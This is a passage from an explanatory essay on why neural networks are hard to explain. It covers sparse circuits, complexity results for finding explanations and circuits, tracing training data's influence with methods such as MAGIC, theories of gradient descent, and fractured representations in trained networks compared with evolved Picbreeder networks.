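The last two models differ only in the limit, so the number of parameters can't explain the gap between them. Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind 15 of the sparse model's predictions. In 14 cases, 50 or fewer units were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the full model gave to its answer, and the median was 12 units.

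These results come from small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to catch up. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, a single concept was often spread across several units.

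A small circuit may also misrepresent what the full network does. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated Gao and colleagues' main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. Freezing most of a network can leave a way to reach the right answer that the full network rarely uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness, though the successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least one circuit captured part of the model's actual computation.

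Other evidence for the benefit of sparse weights doesn't depend on small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But removing connections doesn't always help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

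Dense weights don't always produce dense circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of an ordinary language model's neurons are as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Density seems to make networks harder to explain, but nobody has shown that it makes them impossible to explain.

### Three questions about a single output

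Computer scientists can compare kinds of model by asking how long a computer needs to answer questions about them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did this for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

- A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and which never asks the same question twice on one path.
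- A perceptron is a single unit that outputs "yes" if its weighted sum reaches a threshold.
- A multilayer network has hidden layers of ReLUs.

Suppose a bank's perceptron gives loan applicants 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for being an existing customer. It approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who meets all four conditions has 11 points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues ask three questions about such an output:

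- What is the smallest change that would reverse it? Losing the job would leave the applicant with 6 points, which is still enough. Losing both the job and the savings would leave 3, so the answer is two changes.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are? The job and the savings guarantee 8 points, and no single fact guarantees 6, so the answer is two facts.
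- If we fix some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the others lead to "yes"? With a steady job, the applicant needs one more point, so seven of the eight combinations of the other facts are enough.

The first two questions are easy to answer for any perceptron, because a computer can rank the inputs by how much they contribute and start at the top. This works because each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. In a multilayer network it can depend on them, so a change that has no effect by itself may matter a great deal when combined with another.

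Complexity classes describe how quickly the work can grow with the size of the model. For problems in P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking an answer can be hard. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are even harder.

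| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of combinations | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are at least as hard as the other models on every question. These complexity classes measure time relative to a model's size, so the differences in difficulty between the models must come from their structure. This supports the view that size alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to explain.

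The table doesn't settle whether trees or linear models are more transparent. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. The path through a tree always provides a sufficient reason, but a path of 20 questions may include many that didn't affect the result. For perceptrons, counting combinations is hard, but a computer can efficiently approximate the number, or find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers like the bank's points. Neither method works for multilayer networks in general.

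Depth also matters. The basic results already apply to networks with few layers, so Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification to compare shallow and deep ones. They proved that, under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory and with limited weight precision, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

The proofs also show which properties the difficulty doesn't depend on. A ReLU can act as a logic gate. If the inputs are 0 or 1, for example, max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. A network of such units can compute any logical formula, such as a list of conditions like "x1 or x5 or not x9" that must all hold. Deciding whether any change to the inputs could turn the network's "no" into a "yes" then means deciding whether the formula has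 a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

Such a network can be built using only whole numbers, with at most three inputs per unit, so this kind of difficulty doesn't require continuity, irregular weights or dense connections. It does require non-linearity, because without activation functions the layers would collapse into a perceptron, for which the question is easy. Sparse connections may make typical trained networks easier to explain, but they don't guarantee it.

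The same construction works for random forests. The forest has 100 small trees that each check one of the conditions and 99 trees that always vote "no", so a majority votes "yes" only if all 100 conditions hold. Each tree is easy to understand, but there is no known quick way to tell, for every such forest, whether any input produces a "yes".

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Barceló and colleagues' questions concern a model's inputs and outputs, whereas Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied questions about the units inside multilayer networks. One is whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network when the other units are removed. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit must match the network on a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it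 must match on every possible input. The second, harder version is more relevant to inference-opacity, which concerns what a network does in general.

Adolfi and colleagues found that none of the restrictions they considered was enough to make the search for small circuits tractable. They considered limits on the network's number of layers, number of input and output units, and size of weights and biases, as well as limits on the circuit's depth, width and number of units. Searching for small circuits in a shallow network with small weights can therefore still be hard.

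Changing the question helps more:

- A computer can quickly find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without. One way is to remove units one at a time until the output changes, and then put the last one back. For a network of 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 removals, but the circuit may still contain many useless units.
- It can quickly find units that respond strongly to all the examples of a concept and weakly to a set of other examples.
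- It can test whether an output survives the loss of any few units from a suspected group, provided that the group is small. For 20 units, there are about a million combinations to test.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some mixed results in research on circuits. A common method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. The method is fast, so it probably can't find the smallest circuit in every network, and the circuit it finds may work on the test data but not on other data.

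This also affects how to read Gao and colleagues' comparison. They found circuits in sparse models that were one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models, but their search can miss smaller circuits, and it sometimes left unnecessary units that they had to remove by hand. Part of the difference could arise because small circuits are harder to find in dense models. Even so, such circuits are of little use in explaining a dense model if nobody can find them.

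### Hard kinds of model and easy members

All these results concern the worst case. If a problem is hard for multilayer networks, no method can quickly solve it for every such network, assuming P and NP differ. The problem may still be easy for a particular network, such as the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs to check, or the modular-addition network.

Worst-case results therefore give reason to doubt promises of a tool that will explain any network, but they don't imply that a given network can't be explained. Training might favour networks whose structure makes them easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence isn't very strong, since the problem could be with the methods rather than the networks.

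Hard problems can also be manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a computer can efficiently translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into the problem of finding a solution to a logical formula. That problem is NP-complete, but existing programs solve many real cases reasonably well. There is probably no such efficient translation for circuits that must work on every input.

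People may still lack an explanation of a model when a computer can easily answer questions about it. In a decision tree with a million branches, software can quickly find the smallest change to the input that would reverse any output. If the tree decides loans, a rejected applicant could learn that she would have got one with more savings. But an expert who asked the same question about thousands of applicants would have thousands of answers, and might still not know how the tree treats applicants in general. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they suggest extending it to questions about a whole model. Some of these questions are computationally hard even for simple models. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves this for the problem of checking whether a set of a perceptron's inputs always determines its output,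 whatever values those inputs take.

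## Step-by-step training and training-opacity

An expert who could explain every output of a finished network might still not know how training produced its weights. Søgaard thinks this second problem has little to do with size. He imagines a network with only two parameters. Anyone can read them, but thousands or millions of training examples have adjusted each one, some of them several times, and its final value may depend on their order. According to Søgaard, this order is random and is either never stored or deleted once training is complete. Experts then can't say how the data led to the two values, so the network is training-opaque.

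The order of training steps matters in deep networks because each step of gradient descent only moves to nearby weights, usually ones with a lower loss. Training can get stuck at any of many local minima, and the training history determines which one it reaches.

### Two examples in two orders

A perceptron that changes its weights only when it makes an error is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has no bias and two weights, which both start at 0. It outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Whenever it outputs "no" for an example that should get a "yes", the learning rule adds the example's inputs to the weights. The training data are two "yes" examples, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

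| Order | Weights after the first example | Weights after the second | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |
| (1, 1), then (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes |

In both orders, the update on the first example makes the perceptron classify the second correctly, so the second changes nothing. Whether (1, 1) changes the weights therefore depends on the order. Both trained perceptrons classify the training examples correctly, but they classify (0, 1) differently.

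Søgaard also uses perceptrons to make this point, but this perceptron isn't training-opaque. Someone who sees the weights (1, 1) and the two examples can work out that (1, 1) came first, even if nobody recorded it. Søgaard concluded from one transparent model that continuity isn't sufficient for opacity. By the same standard, this perceptron shows that incrementality isn't sufficient for training-opacity, even without a convergence guarantee. His two-parameter network is harder to explain than the perceptron because its training was much longer. It shows that training can be opaque with few parameters, but not that it can be opaque with few updates.

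A large number of updates isn't sufficient either. A Naive Bayes classifier can update its counts after each of a million examples, and we can explain the result without knowing the order of the examples. ID5R, the incremental tree-building algorithm that Søgaard accepts as an exception, also counts how often each attribute value has occurred with each class at each node. When a new example changes which attribute is best to test first, the algorithm moves that test up and rearranges the branches below it.

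Suppose the examples are a red box in class 1, a blue cylinder in class 0 and a red cylinder in class 0. If the red box and the blue cylinder come first, colour and shape separate them equally well, and the tree may start with colour. After the red cylinder arrives, only shape separates the classes, so ID5R moves shape to the top. If the two red objects come first, the tree starts with shape and keeps it. The final counts are sums, so they and the final tree are the same in every order. The related algorithms ID4 and ID5 don't guarantee this, and Søgaard says they lead to training-opacity.

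The result of gradient descent can also stop depending on the order of the examples if training continues for long enough. Suppose a linear unit with two weights, both starting at 0, should output exactly 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each step adds half the error, multiplied by the inputs, to the weights. After one pass through the data, the weights are (0.75, 0.25) in one order and (0.75, 0.5) in the other. After 20 passes, both are within 0.01 of (1, 0), the only weights that fit both examples. The output weights of the XOR network, which also depended on the order after one step on each of two examples, would converge in the same way. Deep networks usually have no such guarantee, because many different settings of their weights fit the data.

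### Keeping a record of the training

Søgaard also assumes that the order of the training data is lost. This is often true, but the order isn't hard to store. Computers usually shuffle data with a random-number generator whose starting value, the seed, determines the whole order, so recording that one number can be enough. Some developers publish much more. For example, the research group EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with the training data in their exact order and 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) per model.

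*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying a recorded training log as a straightforward way to account for data order, batch composition and changes in the learning rate. Rounding differences can make a repeated run drift from the original, but these errors were relatively small in the paper's experiments. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, repeated a run of 30,518 steps with bit-for-bit identical results. So the order is lost because of engineers' habits, not because training is incremental.

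Søgaard accepts that anyone who has a network's training history can access its origins. But people can't take in a complete history any more easily than a printout of every multiplication. He estimates that summarising the training of a network with n parameters on m batches of data means summarising at least m × n² interactions. With a million of each, that is 10¹⁸. He suggests instead predicting the final parameters from a small set of d dataset characteristics, which reduces the total to d × n, or 50 million for 50 characteristics. He admits that this skips the individual steps and may still leave too much for people to understand.

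*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* takes nearly the opposite view, that there is nothing opaque about how people train networks. The learning algorithm is short and well documented, and students in a first course often have to program it themselves. This is right about the procedure, but it doesn't explain how the procedure led to a particular set of weights. For example, the perceptron's learning rule fits in one sentence, but we can't tell from the rule alone which of the two examples was responsible for the weights.

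### Tracing a prediction back to the data

People often want to know less than how every weight came about. The woman with the high risk of schizophrenia might ask only which earlier patients' records led to her score. Søgaard compares an answer to this question to a doctor telling a patient that her symptoms match those of past cancer patients. He considers existing answers of this kind unreliable, because two networks that start from different weights or train on the data in a different order will learn from different examples.

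The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. This is far too slow to do for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

change in the parameters when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g

Here n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the loss on example z, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters.

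The simplest case is a model with one parameter that learns the average of some numbers, with half the squared difference as its loss. For the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the parameter is 5. We can estimate the effect of removing the 10 from the gradient of its loss, which is 5 − 10 = −5, and the curvature, which is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the count of numbers gives a change of −5/(1 × 5) = −1, so the estimated parameter is 4. The average of the other four numbers is 3.75. The estimate gets closer to the actual average when there are more numbers.

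Koh and Liang estimated how individual training images influenced a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, the estimates closely matched the effects of retraining. But the method assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, in which case the order of the data doesn't affect the result. Deep networks don't meet this assumption, and the best methods for them before 2025 typically produced estimates that correlated only moderately with the results of retraining.

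Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made much better predictions by asking how a particular training run would have gone with different data, with the order of the data and the starting weights held fixed. If engineers change the order and the starting weights, retraining produces a different network even with the same data, and no method can predict that difference from the data.

Suppose we train a model with one weight, which starts at 0, on two examples with targets 2 and 4. Each step moves the weight halfway towards one example's target.

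| Order of targets | Final weight | Without the target 2 | Without the target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, then 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first order, the target 2 raises the weight by 1, and the next step halves this effect, so its influence on the final weight is 0.5. In the second order, the weight is already at 2 when the target 2 arrives, so the influence is zero. MAGIC calculates such influences for all examples by working backwards through the training steps, much as backpropagation does through the layers. To estimate the effect of removing several examples, it adds up their influences, but this estimate becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. In the first order, the influences are 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting both from the final weight of 2.5 leaves 0.5, but without any examples the weight would have stayed at 0.

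To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the training data, retrained the model and compared its losses with the predicted ones. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual losses means the method ranked the effects of different removals perfectly.

| Test of MAGIC | Share of data removed | Correlation |
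|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning of the language model Gemma-2B (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.97 |
| Image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 1% | 0.91 |
| Image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 5% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning of a small language model (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | Over 0.99 |

On the first test, earlier methods reached 0.25, and on the second they did no better than chance. However, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computing as the training itself for each prediction it traces. Chen and colleagues tried to use 50 such calculations to cover 500 predictions, and the correlations at 1% fell to 0.34 for images and 0.39 for text.

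The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in the weight given to an example doubles the effect. Many ordinary training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train the network for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves the earliest data out of the analysis.

Large steps make tracing harder too. Deng and colleagues estimated the effect of removing one example from one step. For a small image classifier, their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the true effects at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.09 at 0.001. Larger steps introduce larger errors into the estimates, and these errors accumulate until the end of training.

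### Single examples and kinds of data

Most of these tests covered small networks or fine-tuning, which is a short period of extra training. Lee and colleagues tried MAGIC on language models that they trained from scratch, half on web text and half on artificial arithmetic problems. The arithmetic data included worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal instructions and lines of code. They trained the models on problems that multiply and then add, and used problems that add and then multiply, such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3", only for the test. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, learned to solve all 200 test problems.

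Tracing influence through the full training of a model with 86 million parameters failed. The calculated derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and nearly half the scores became too large for the computer to represent. When Lee and colleagues limited the growth, every score was finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance. The method worked well over short stretches, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 for four periods of 100 steps in the larger model.

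Even these scores were only valid for one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimisation method, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the original, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The kinds of data were much more consistent across runs, with worked examples and single facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

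Lee and colleagues also deleted one kind of arithmetic at a time and continued training from a point where the larger model had just started to solve test problems. The results are averages of three runs:

| Deleted data | Test problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal instructions | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have helped partly by teaching the model how to write its answers. Still, an expert can attribute this model's success on the test mostly to the worked examples, although she can't say which of them made a given weight positive.

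Whether this counts against training-opacity depends on what "in general" means in Søgaard's definition. If experts only have to say which kinds of data produced which abilities, they can sometimes do so for an incrementally trained network with millions of parameters, even without knowing the order of the data. If they have to trace individual weights to individual examples, nobody has come close to doing so for a full training run of this size.

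### Sensitivity, feedback and foresight

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to features that networks share with complex natural systems, not to missing records or limited memory. Researchers who have the code, the settings and the data have a complete and accurate description of the training, yet they struggle to explain much of what happens in it. One example is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new cases right long after it has memorised its training data.

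One of these is sensitivity to the starting point. Biologists use the following rule to model how the size of a population changes from one generation to the next:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

When r = 4, x is 0.530 after ten generations if it starts at 0.51, and 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. Stein and Raidl think that a network's exact starting weights matter less than the distribution from which engineers draw them. They cite one experiment in which a network learned nothing useful until the researchers changed a single parameter of this distribution, and another in which such a change altered the test error by up to 12%.

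Other experiments suggest that the exact weights also matter. Summers and Dinneen reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that changing a single bit of the starting weights led to very different final weights. Altıntaş and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that tiny changes early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that runs quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. This may help explain why MAGIC works better after a few hundred steps of ordinary training.

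The second feature is the feedback between the weights and the gradient. Stein and Raidl suspect that this feedback is why researchers have no useful formula for the path the weights take in realistic networks. Researchers instead have to generalise from experiments, and others sometimes can't reproduce their results.

The third is sensitivity to the data and their order. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to less regular shapes, and their final performance depended on when the switch happened. Stein and Raidl also cite a result by Koh and Liang, in which an invisible change to one training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images, an effect nobody could have anticipated by looking at the training image.

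A system can have any of these features and still be easy to explain. The population rule with r = 4, for example, has an exact solution:

x after n generations = sin²(2ⁿ · θ)

θ is the angle for which sin²θ equals the starting value. The angle and any small error in it double in every generation, so nearby starting values soon lead to very different results.

Researchers also understand one reason why networks are sensitive to the distribution of the starting weights. Suppose each unit has n inputs and the weights have variance v. A ReLU sets about half of the units' weighted sums to zero, so each layer multiplies the average squared signal by about n·v/2. If v is 1/n, this average halves at every layer, and about a billionth of it remains after 30 layers. If v is 2/n, it stays about the same. Kaiming He and colleagues derived this value in 2015, and engineers can use it without trial and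 error.

Such examples cast doubt on Stein and Raidl's suggestion that some learning opacity may be irreducible because networks couldn't learn in the same way without the three features. The solution of the population rule shows that researchers can understand a sensitive system without making it less sensitive. The opacity is irreducible only if real networks have no such explanations, and Stein and Raidl don't show that. The examples don't refute the claim that the three features contribute to learning opacity.

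*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further and calls optimisation "structurally resistant to predictive intuition". It argues that researchers design a network's layout and loss function with some idea of what they will do, but can't foresee what kind of minimum training will find, and understand the learned features only afterwards. This would make training hard to predict, but not necessarily training-opaque in Søgaard's sense. His definition doesn't require foresight, and people can explain events that nobody predicted, as historians do with some wars.

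### Training that people can work out on paper

The smallest possible deep network has two weights, one after the other, and no activation function, so its output is a·b·x. Suppose every training example follows the rule that the output should equal the input, and the loss is half the squared error. Any pair of weights with a·b = 1 is a solution, such as 1 and 1, or 100 and 0.01. For an example with x = 1, gradient descent changes the weights like this:

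new a = a + ε·(1 − a·b)·b

new b = b + ε·(1 − a·b)·a

Each weight's step depends on the other weight, so training involves feedback. But if the steps are very small, a² and b² change by the same amount, so a² − b² stays constant. If a starts at 1.25 and b at 0.25, the difference is always 1.5. The only positive weights with that difference and a product of 1 are about 1.41 and 0.71, so training must end there. Examples with other values of x move the weights along the same curve at a different speed, and the order of the examples doesn't change where training ends.

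Like Søgaard's imaginary network, this one has two parameters and may have been trained on a million examples in an order nobody recorded. Anyone who knows the starting weights can still calculate the final weights without knowing the order. If the training steps are large or the examples contradict each other, the order can affect the final weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found exact solutions for larger networks of this kind in 2014. Such networks learn strong patterns before weak ones. In the two-weight network, if both weights start at 0.01, the product takes little more than half as long to reach half its target when the target is 2 as when it is 1. The product barely changes at first, because each weight's step is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. This gives a simple explanation of why a network can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly,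 though these networks can only compute weighted sums.

Theorists often begin studying networks with activation functions by assuming infinitely wide layers. Suppose a network's output depends on n weights, and changing any one of them by 1 changes the output by 1/√n. Training can then raise the output by 1 by moving every weight by 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 weights and 0.001 with a million. In an extremely wide network, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the gradient of the output with respect to each weight hardly changes during training. The complicated feedback nearly disappears, and training becomes like fitting a weighted sum. If the network can fit all the examples, repeated passes over them with a squared loss and small steps lead to the same function whatever the order of the examples, as they did for the linear unit with two weights. Greater size can therefore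 make training easier to explain, although Søgaard holds that it makes predictions harder to explain.

Real networks have layers of finite width. The blog post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* summarises a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, who start from infinite width and then add corrections for layers that are large but finite. The post compares this to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of its individual atoms. According to the theory, a network needs finite width to learn useful representations, but behaves chaotically if it is about as deep as it is wide. A theory of training doesn't automatically explain what a trained network does. One reader objected that the post's title used "opaque" in an unusual sense, because if GPT-3 wrongly stated that Geneva was the capital of Switzerland, the theory wouldn't reveal whether it was only pretending not to know. The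 post's author conceded that this might be right.

Until recently, there was no good theory even for the simplest form of gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step. In a talk called *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2025) said that existing theory couldn't explain why this method converges in deep learning. The method doesn't process examples in any order, so a learning process can be opaque without being incremental in Søgaard's sense.

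The usual step size should be too large for the loss to keep falling. If the loss is ½·c·w², where c is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate ε multiplies w by 1 − ε·c. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 3, the factor is −0.5, so w changes sign at each step but approaches zero. With a curvature of 5, the factor is −1.5, so w moves further from zero at each step. The limit is a curvature of 2/ε, which is 4 here. Networks often reach this limit during training, but their loss continues to fall in the long run.

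The two-weight network shows how this can happen. The curvature at a solution is a² + b², so a solution with unequal weights has higher curvature than one with equal weights. Suppose a starts at 2.1 and b at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5. Very small steps would lead to a solution with a curvature of 4.6, above the limit of 4. With the larger steps, the weights instead jump back and forth. Each jump multiplies a² − b² by 1 − ε²(1 − a·b)², which makes the weights a little less unequal. They settle at about 1.74 and 0.57, where the curvature is 3.4, low enough for the jumps to die out.

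In 2025, Cohen and others published equations for the average path of the weights, which they call the central flow. The equations leave out the individual jumps but include their effect on the curvature, and they accurately predicted the long-term path of real networks. But they apply to training on the whole dataset at once, not to training on small batches in a random order, which is the case Søgaard has in mind.

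In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of the important properties and statistics of training is emerging from research results. With such a theory, the builders of a medical network might be able to predict how quickly it will learn or how large its weights will become. But they would probably still need the history of that training run to find out which patients' records made a particular weight positive.

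## Gradient descent as a source of inference-opacity

Gradient descent might make deep networks inference-opaque as well as training-opaque. Someone who writes a program can usually say how it works, but nobody writes the weights that gradient descent produces. This might be why experts struggle to explain a deep network's outputs.

### Identical networks with different histories

Søgaard rejects this idea with a thought experiment. Some learning algorithms start from random weights and change them only when the network makes a mistake. Suppose such an algorithm trains network A on many examples. With enormous luck, the random initial weights of network B could be the same as A's final weights, and B would then need no training data. Experts would find the two networks equally hard to explain, so Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity doesn't depend on training history.

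With a small model, this takes much less luck. The perceptron that learned from two examples ended with the weights (1, 1) when the examples came in one of the two possible orders. Drawing each weight at random from −1, 0 and 1 would give the same pair once in nine attempts on average. Design and training can also lead to the same weights. If the hidden layer of the XOR network is fixed, gradient descent eventually brings the network's output weights to 1 and −2, the values in the textbook solution.

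The argument assumes that experts have only the weights to go on. An expert who knows where a network came from may be better off, for example because its designer told her how it works. But the designer's explanation is equally true of a trained network with the same weights, and the expert could use it for both once she saw that the weights matched. A network's history can help people find an explanation, but it doesn't change which explanations are correct.

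### Algorithms that nobody wrote

Duede, presenting Creel's account of transparency, writes that we can't know which algorithm a network uses "precisely because the algorithm is developed autonomously during training". If this means that training alone makes an algorithm unknowable, it is wrong, as the identical copies and one of Duede's own examples show. The weights of a linear regression come from an automatic fit to data, but he considers a simple regression easy to understand.

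A more plausible claim is that gradient descent tends to produce networks that are harder to read than those produced in other ways. The identical copies are no evidence against this. Doctors may write more illegible notes than teachers do, even though two identical notes are equally hard to read whoever wrote them. To test the claim, researchers need to compare networks trained by gradient descent with networks whose weights were produced in other ways.

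### Networks compiled from programs

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, without training. Researchers know in advance which algorithm such a network uses, so they can test their interpretability tools by checking whether the tools identify that algorithm correctly.

Compiled networks are only weak evidence that gradient descent is to blame, because researchers who understand one have the program as well as the weights. Without the program, they might find it hard to read too, much as programmers struggle with machine code when they don't have the source. It is easy to disguise even the XOR network:

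h1 = max(0, 5·x1 + 5·x2)

h2 = max(0, 0.2·x1 + 0.2·x2 − 0.2)

y = 0.2·h1 − 10·h2

This computes the same function as before, but it takes longer to see that h1 is based on a count of the 1s. A programmer could also add thousands of units whose effects cancel out. A network can therefore be hard to read even when a person chose every weight.

Compiled networks are also much simpler than the trained networks people most want to understand. *Tracr* says its compiler will probably never produce a full language model, so nobody can compare a compiled chatbot with a trained one. It suggests testing how well researchers understand parts of a trained network by replacing them with compiled parts. If the network kept working as before, that would be good evidence that the researchers knew what the trained parts did.

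### The same skull from two kinds of search

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but developed in very different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputting the pixel's colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then changed the parents' networks at random, sometimes adding units or connections. There was no target picture, but users built on each other's work, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

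Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, which it did almost perfectly. Because the only input is a position, they could also draw every unit's activity as a picture.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through later ones, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network doesn't treat the two sides symmetrically in any of its 12 hidden layers. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into separate mechanisms, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent affect each other.

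Two formulas for the distance from a vertical line illustrate fracture:

w·|x|

a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x)

If every weight is 1, the formulas agree everywhere. Doubling w doubles the result on both sides, but doubling a doubles it only on the right. Kumar and colleagues varied the weights of their networks in the same way. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing the weights of the trained networks, however, mostly produced meaningless distortions.

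Every training step used all the pixels at once, so the order of the examples can't explain the difference. Incrementality in Søgaard's sense therefore isn't what makes these networks fractured.

Networks with only ReLUs were fractured too, so the fracture doesn't seem to depend on the evolved networks' unusual mixture of activation functions, such as sines and bell curves, which might not suit gradient descent. The trained skull network could still be well organised along directions that don't line up with single units. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer using the directions in which its activity varied most, but it looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and this still distorted the trained skull but not the evolved one. These checks are sensible, though the main comparison covers only three pictures, and people judged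 the results by eye.

### Human taste and fixed targets

The two kinds of search differ in more than their use of gradients. NEAT starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them. People also tend to find symmetry beautiful, and the skull's ancestors became symmetric early, between 20 and 36 iterations into the search. The users may have created much of the network's order by choosing pictures they liked.

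Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI agents. One skull the agents evolved changed smoothly when its network was perturbed, and the network was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent to produce a skull. Human users may therefore not be essential to this result, although the agents could have learned human taste from their training data.

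The lack of a target may matter more than either NEAT or the users. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley studied evolution towards a goal chosen in advance. According to Kumar and colleagues, when NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures, its networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This hints that fracture can occur without gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues therefore blame only "conventional" gradient descent, which trains a fixed layout towards a single objective, and they expect other methods to have the same problem when they pursue a fixed objective.

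### Gradient descent with a different layout or loss

Changing the rest of the setup can reduce fracture, which suggests that gradient descent alone isn't enough to cause it. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, drew new values for its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its units became symmetric, though it never became as well organised as the original.

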